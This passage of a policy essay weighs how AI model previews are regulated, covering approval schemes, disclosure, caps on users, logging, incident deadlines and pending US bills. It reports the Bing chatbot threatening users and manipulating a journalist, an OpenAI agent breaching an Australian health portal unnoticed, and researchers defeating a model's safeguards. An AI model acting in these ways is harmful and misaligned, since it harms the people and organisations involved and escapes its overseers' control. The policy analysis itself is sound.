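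The two institutes disagree less than this suggests. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants regulators to handle context-dependent risks at the application level and to examine the model itself for dangers that could spread across many uses. Hacking ability is a danger of the second kind because it is present wherever the model is used, whereas unfair hiring decisions depend heavily on how an employer uses the system. A rule that covered only applications would do little about the hacking risk that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview.

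AI Now also observes that the FDA has the most power before a product reaches the market and much less afterwards. Makena and the pesticide cases support this. The difference is probably smaller for hosted AI models, since the June directive showed how quickly a government can get one switched off.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet. A regulator needs to know what counts as a new product, who is making it and whether they ran the required tests. These conditions could develop, because the high cost of training advanced models may keep the number of developers manageable, and the companies that supply the computers can see large training runs. American drug regulation itself began in 1906 with powers that applied only after products went on sale. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval but reaches a similar view. It urges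 governments to consider approval seriously but to put several other measures in place first.

The FDA had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), but none of them used generative AI. Most relied on fixed algorithms that reviewers could examine. The FDA can clearly regulate some AI well, but its experience with these devices is little evidence of whether it could assess a chatbot that changes every month.

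### Objections to an FDA for AI

*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Three years later, OpenAI objected to a government review of its model becoming the norm. The White House's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, again ruled out formal licensing in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

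Critics worry most about cost and delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back one advanced model could slow progress across the economy, and that large companies can survive a long review more easily than start-ups. This objection is serious for a review as long as a drug trial, but much weaker for a wait like GPT-5.6 Sol's 13 days. AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* also expresses doubt that mandatory vetting would improve security much.

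Another critical essay, *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug*, says drug regulation works because entering the industry is expensive, the product is physical and development is slow. The last two are good points of contrast with AI. The first is less convincing for the most advanced models, which only a few companies can afford to train, but it does distinguish drug makers from the many businesses that adapt existing models.

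The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that no one knows what would make a model safe enough to release, and expects officials to punish companies they dislike. The secrecy of the US framework supports the first complaint, although publishing the criteria would partly answer it. The second is harder to dismiss because PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had been reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

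Waiting to impose safety requirements can also cause harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that the United States made drug approval mandatory only after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation offers a better precedent. Industry leaders backed federal certification in 1926 because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without it. Even so, a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956 led to much stricter standards.

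An alternative is to supervise AI developers continuously, as regulators do with financial companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the administration might settle on a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Continuous supervision suits products that change every few weeks, but it requires a large staff. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners at American government agencies in 2022. An industry-funded body would also have to avoid depending on the companies it supervises. AI Now sees this problem at the FDA, where by one estimate company fees pay for 65% of the agency's work and officials negotiate with the industry over how to spend the money.

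## Which duties an AI preview should carry

Laws in the EU and California already apply to many previews, but legislators, companies and researchers disagree about whether they start applying at the right time. Some want every duty to begin when the first outside user gets access. Others would add duties as access widens or models get more dangerous, impose lighter duties on previews because they expose faults, or regulate the company whether or not it releases anything.

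### Full duties from the first outside access

The case for imposing duties early is that a model can do harm as soon as someone outside the company can use it, whatever the developer calls it. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from that year would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking part in a federal testing program, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. A company that offered a preview outside the program for 22 days, the length of Google's delay in 2025, would owe at least $22 million. By comparison, California can seek at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

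An early trigger is also hard to evade, because a company would gain nothing by keeping a model in preview or calling its first customers testers.

American courts may already apply some of this reasoning after an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, which can be stricter than what was common. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Similarly, if an untested preview injured somebody, the fact that other companies don't test their previews either would be a weak defense.

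The main drawback of strict early duties is that they could discourage early testing. If sharing a model with one outside researcher triggered every duty, developers would share it later, when faults are harder to fix, or with fewer people. California's exclusion for evaluators solves much of this problem, but it revives the dispute over who is really evaluating the model.

### Duties that grow with access and danger

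The second position is that a weak model released to 20 vetted users does not need the same safeguards as a dangerous one released to the public. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories sort models into hazard levels, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs. Each level would have its own safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government would publish them within six months.

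The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by Ball (2025), would require a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes its release stages, for example a "limited preview with constraints" followed by a broader release once the model meets set criteria. The developer would still write those criteria, but outsiders could at least see what "preview" meant and what would end it.

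Scaling duties to danger is difficult for previews, because nobody knows how dangerous a model is until it has been tested, and a preview may come out before testing is complete. A regulator could address this by assigning every untested model a high danger level and lowering it as results arrive. That would reverse Google's 2025 approach, which required the least documentation for the least finished models.

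Access can also widen faster than a company can write a report. Google took four days to open Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to everyone. If a duty applied at one million users, a company would therefore have to fulfill it before being allowed to reach that number.

### Lighter duties for previews

Supporters of lighter duties argue that previews reveal faults developers would not have found on their own. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, is a good example. Microsoft opened it to a limited group on February 7, 2023, and within days users were posting hostile replies from it, including threats. In a two-hour conversation, it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

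Microsoft said on February 15 that conversations of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repeat itself or answer in a tone the company had not intended. It argued that it could improve such an unfamiliar product only by having people use it. Two days later it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, and within a week it began to relax the limits.

This supports the argument for previews fairly well. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022. But the public learned how badly long conversations could go only when ordinary users had them. Microsoft had a partial fix in place 10 days after launch, and the known harm was mostly embarrassment.

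Microsoft received a warning before the Bing preview began. In November 2022, a user in India complained on its support forum about rude replies from a test version of the chatbot, called Sydney. That earlier trial had exposed at least part of the problem, and Microsoft either missed the complaint or did not act on it effectively. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, 35 days after the preview began, and only then did Microsoft confirm which model its testers had been using. Microsoft could have published a report on the first day and set a shorter limit on conversations, and still learned everything important from the preview.

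The other argument for lighter duties concerns small companies. Perault, writing in *AI Model Facts* for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, argues that a large company can hand a disclosure law to its lawyers, whereas a start-up may not even have a general counsel. He adds that penalties for mistakes make it expensive to get every detail right. The burden grows if each state requires different information.

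Perault also expects courts to strike down some of these laws. A federal appeals court has ruled against two California laws that made internet companies report on risks to children or on their content policies, because the laws compelled the companies to express opinions. The government has more freedom to require information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not too burdensome to provide. A requirement to list completed tests and their results would probably be safer in court than a requirement to forecast the harm a model might cause.

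His alternative is a short fact sheet with details such as the release date, supported languages, training data cutoff and scores on standard benchmarks. It would do little for safety, since it need not include any dangerous-capability results. But even this modest proposal has no exception for previews. Developers would publish the sheet with each new model and update it when something material changed.

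Lawmakers concerned about small companies should exempt them by size, as California does for its more demanding duties, rather than exempt previews, which Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also release.

### Duties tied to the developer or the calendar

A model can also be dangerous before any release, because someone may steal it or it may escape its developer's control. Kierans and colleagues add that companies may use their best models internally for long periods to speed up their own research, without outsiders being able to see what is happening. They want documentation and outside checks from the earliest stages of development.

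Rules triggered by a model's release can even make this worse. If the paperwork is due at release, a company can postpone it by keeping the model internal. The deadline also falls in the busiest weeks of a launch, when staff are under pressure to finish anything blocking the release, even if they do it poorly. A quarterly report covering internal and released models would avoid both problems.

Ball's draft ties duties to the company, covering developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 36 months. They would have to explain in their published frameworks how they manage the risks of using their own models and when they will publish assessments of those risks.

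Reporting on a fixed schedule can miss previews that companies release and withdraw between reports. Microsoft promises to keep a preview available for only about 90 days, so a quarterly report might first describe a model in the week the company withdrew it. Ball's draft has a similar gap, because a company that crosses the spending threshold has 120 days after its audited accounts show the spending to publish its framework. A fast-growing start-up could release several previews in that time.

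It makes more sense to split the duties. A company's framework, internal use and incident reporting do not depend on any one model, so the duties covering them can apply to the company on a regular schedule. Test results are specific to a model, and people need them when they start using it.

### A report on the first day

A developer should already have test results when it decides to release a preview, since it needs them to make the decision. Publishing a short factual report that day would add little work. The report should identify the version tested, list the tests and their results, and describe the safeguards. Longer analysis could follow within, say, 30 days, which would relieve some of the pressure on staff.

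The report should also include how long outside testers had access to the model, because readers can tell little about how much testing a group such as METR could do from seeing its name in a system card. miclchen used Claude to collect the access periods that companies and testers had disclosed, then spot-checked the results.

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
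| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, starting 4 weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
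| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. Of these nine launches, only GPT-5 came close. Many companies disclose no period, so the launches in the table may not be typical, and some testers may have had longer than the published dates suggest.

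Testers who get a model shortly before launch can run out of time to assess it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the launch. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take too long and gave no formal assessment. A reader who knew only that Apollo had received the model could easily have assumed that Apollo found no problems.

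A limited preview could give outside testers the weeks of testing time they lack, if they kept testing while only a few customers had access. The developer would need to wait for the testers' results before releasing the model to everyone, and OpenAI and Google have had little commercial reason to wait.

### A label that lists unfinished tests

The label "experimental" would be more useful if developers had to list the important tests still under way and give a date for each. To label Gemini 2.5 Pro accurately in late March 2025, Google would have had to disclose that the UK AI Security Institute had not yet received the model. Customers could then have decided whether to wait.

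The label should appear in the app before first use, since few people read a developer's documentation. It costs little, even for a start-up, and because it is factual, it should raise few of the constitutional problems that worry Perault.

It would not help bystanders, and dishonest companies could leave things out, as some sellers of antibody tests did. But a regulator could check it quickly by asking the named testers whether they had finished.

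### A cap on users or uses

A cap protects people who never see a label. It can limit who uses a model, as Anthropic's partner list did, or what they do with it, as Microsoft's five-turn limit did. But a cap also reduces what the developer learns.

If each session has the same small chance *p* of showing a certain fault, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* sessions. The table extends the earlier example, in which 20 customers together produce 20,000 sessions a day, to more common and rarer faults.

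| How often the fault occurs | Sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it | Days needed | Chance of seeing it within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 sessions | 30,000 | 1.5 | Almost 100% |
| Once in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 | 95% |
| Once in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 150 | 26% |

In a two-week preview of this size, the developer would therefore find fairly rare faults but probably miss very rare ones. If the developer then released the model to the public and got 100 million sessions a day, the fault in the last row would occur about 100 times a day.

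The cap is worth having because it gives the developer time to fix a fault before many people encounter it. The fault in the middle row occurs about once every five days in the preview. In the public app it would occur 1,000 times a day, so 1,000 people would encounter it if the developer took a day to notice and fix it. That may be tolerable if the fault is an odd reply. But even the three occurrences expected in 300,000 sessions are too many if the fault produces instructions that help someone poison a water supply, so the developer should look for that kind of fault in closed tests instead.

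The calculation assumes that the model stays the same, that sessions do not affect one another, that the preview's users behave like later ones, and that somebody recognizes the fault. Bing shows how the third assumption can fail. Its worst replies came in long conversations, and a trial with customers who asked one question at a time could have run for months without showing them. If the fourth assumption fails and reviewers notice only one occurrence in 10, the developer needs 10 times as many sessions.

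The calculation does not work for deliberate misuse. An attacker keeps changing the request until something works, rather than waiting for a fault to turn up at random, then repeats the method and perhaps publishes it. The rate can be zero for weeks and then jump as soon as one person succeeds. Selected customers have little reason to try, so 300,000 harmless sessions provide almost no evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Amazon's researchers, who were looking for a way around Fable 5's safeguards, found one within days of its release.

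A developer can widen access as trouble-free sessions accumulate if the concern is accidental faults, but for misuse it should do so only after skilled people have attacked the safeguards and it has published how much effort the attacks took.

### Logging

A developer learns little from a cap unless it keeps records. These should at least include the number of sessions for each version of the model and the number of problems that users and automated filters flagged. Without session counts, incident reports would be as hard to interpret as Tesla's crash reports were without mileage.

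Keeping the conversations themselves is more intrusive. People tell chatbots about their health and finances, and some businesses will not use a service that stores their data. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the counts indefinitely and ordinary conversations for a few weeks, and to keep conversations longer only if they are connected to an incident. The regulator should be able to request the counts at any time, but should need a specific reason to see what people wrote.

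### Incident deadlines and the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

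Even counting from the last day of June to the first of September, the gap is 63 days. New York's law will allow 72 hours, the EU Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and California allows 15 days. These deadlines look much shorter, but it isn't clear that any would have helped Australia.

California's definition of an incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a breach with minor effects would probably not count. The EU Code might cover it, but the report would go to the AI Office in Brussels. The deadlines also start when the developer learns or determines that an incident has occurred, so they never start if nobody notices what an agent did.

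A wider definition of a critical safety incident would help. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with an early draft of the federal FRONTIER Act, which did not require actual harm for an event to count. That draft would have been more likely to cover the Medicare breach, although it left out the state laws' category for models that deceive their developers. Ball's draft would even count the first time a model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold, so a company could have to report a bad test result during a preview.

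The most useful addition would be a duty to notify the victim when a developer learns that its model has entered another organization's system. The developer should do this within days, so the organization can close the security gap and check what the model took. This duty should apply equally to previews and finished models. The developer should also preserve the version involved, because investigators will want to test it and the developer may plan to replace a preview within weeks.

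### Notice of model changes

Users need to know when the model they are using no longer matches its safety report. At a minimum, the developer could give each version its own name and keep a dated public list of changes, including changes to the model served under a name such as "chat-latest".

It is harder to decide which changes should lead to new tests. Ball would have developers decide this in their own frameworks. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for "substantial" modifications (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Common criteria would be better, because a developer has a strong interest in treating each update as minor.

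Developers should not have to give advance notice of urgent fixes. Microsoft limited Bing's conversations two days after acknowledging the problem, and a mandatory two-week warning would have prolonged it. The developer could explain such a change afterwards.

### An expiry date

A preview's expiry date should end the developer's permission to leave tests unfinished. When the date arrives, the developer would have to publish the missing results or limit access to the people who were helping with the tests. The model need not be switched off, because businesses build products on previews and would suffer from a sudden shutdown caused by the developer's delay.

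Having previews expire after ninety days would fit how companies already run them. One extension might be reasonable if the developer published its reasons, but repeated extensions would not be. A preview released with every test complete would need no expiry date.

### Approval before release

*Certified Safe* proposes a system modeled on how the FAA certifies aircraft. A developer planning to train a model above a computing threshold would first need authorization, which would set out the security measures, a timeline and estimates of the model's abilities. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating the conditions under which the company could offer it, with instructions for keeping it safe afterwards.

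Such a card could easily cover a preview, for example by allowing use by 50 named customers only. The limits would then be legally binding, unlike most preview terms today. The difficulty is writing a list of requirements specific enough to test and complete enough to justify release. The proposal also lists unauthorized deployment inside the company as a major challenge, since a firm could use the model itself without applying for a card.

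By December 4, 2026, Congress had three main AI bills to choose from, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in when that regulator would first see a preview.

| | What the developer must do | Who tests | Likely effect on a preview |
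|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Publish and follow a safety framework | Independent verification organizations | Depends largely on the developer's framework |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before release | Independent verification organizations | Approval first, if a preview counts as a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests done before the preview, and before internal use |

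The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23 according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, is the lightest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version required the framework to cover decisions about internal use as well as deployment, so a company could not avoid it by using a model only internally. But the company would have much of the say over what a preview requires.

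The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that this version would also take precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Depending on how courts read it, that provision could have blocked other states from copying California's rule that a report is due when the first customer gets access. Trahan's revised bill appears to have removed this problem for previews. Hashim and colleagues say that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

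Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system, and its reach would depend largely on what counts as a release. If giving 20 customers access counts, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed approval before its limited preview. If it doesn't, a developer could run a large preview first and apply for approval afterwards, which is the loophole that Google's use of "experimental" exposed.

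The SAFE AI Act largely avoids this question, because government evaluators would test a model before anyone used it, even inside the company. Representative Celeste Maloy, one of its sponsors, described a more modest aim in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), saying that companies should show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use". Developers would probably prefer Maloy's version, since testing before internal use could slow their research as well as their launches.

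The discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability seems to fit the Medicare breach better than any reporting deadline, provided the law covered victims abroad.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. That would seem inconsistent with Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview.

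Any of these systems needs enough testers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, says he wants a competitive market of independent verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. It also warns, in a critique of another proposal, that a pre-release testing requirement is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every model. Previews would add to that workload, which is a practical reason to test a model thoroughly once and then test only substantial changes.

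Timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its rules would begin in July 2028. At the pace Google set with its Flash models in 2026, a developer could release about 20 models in those 18 months.
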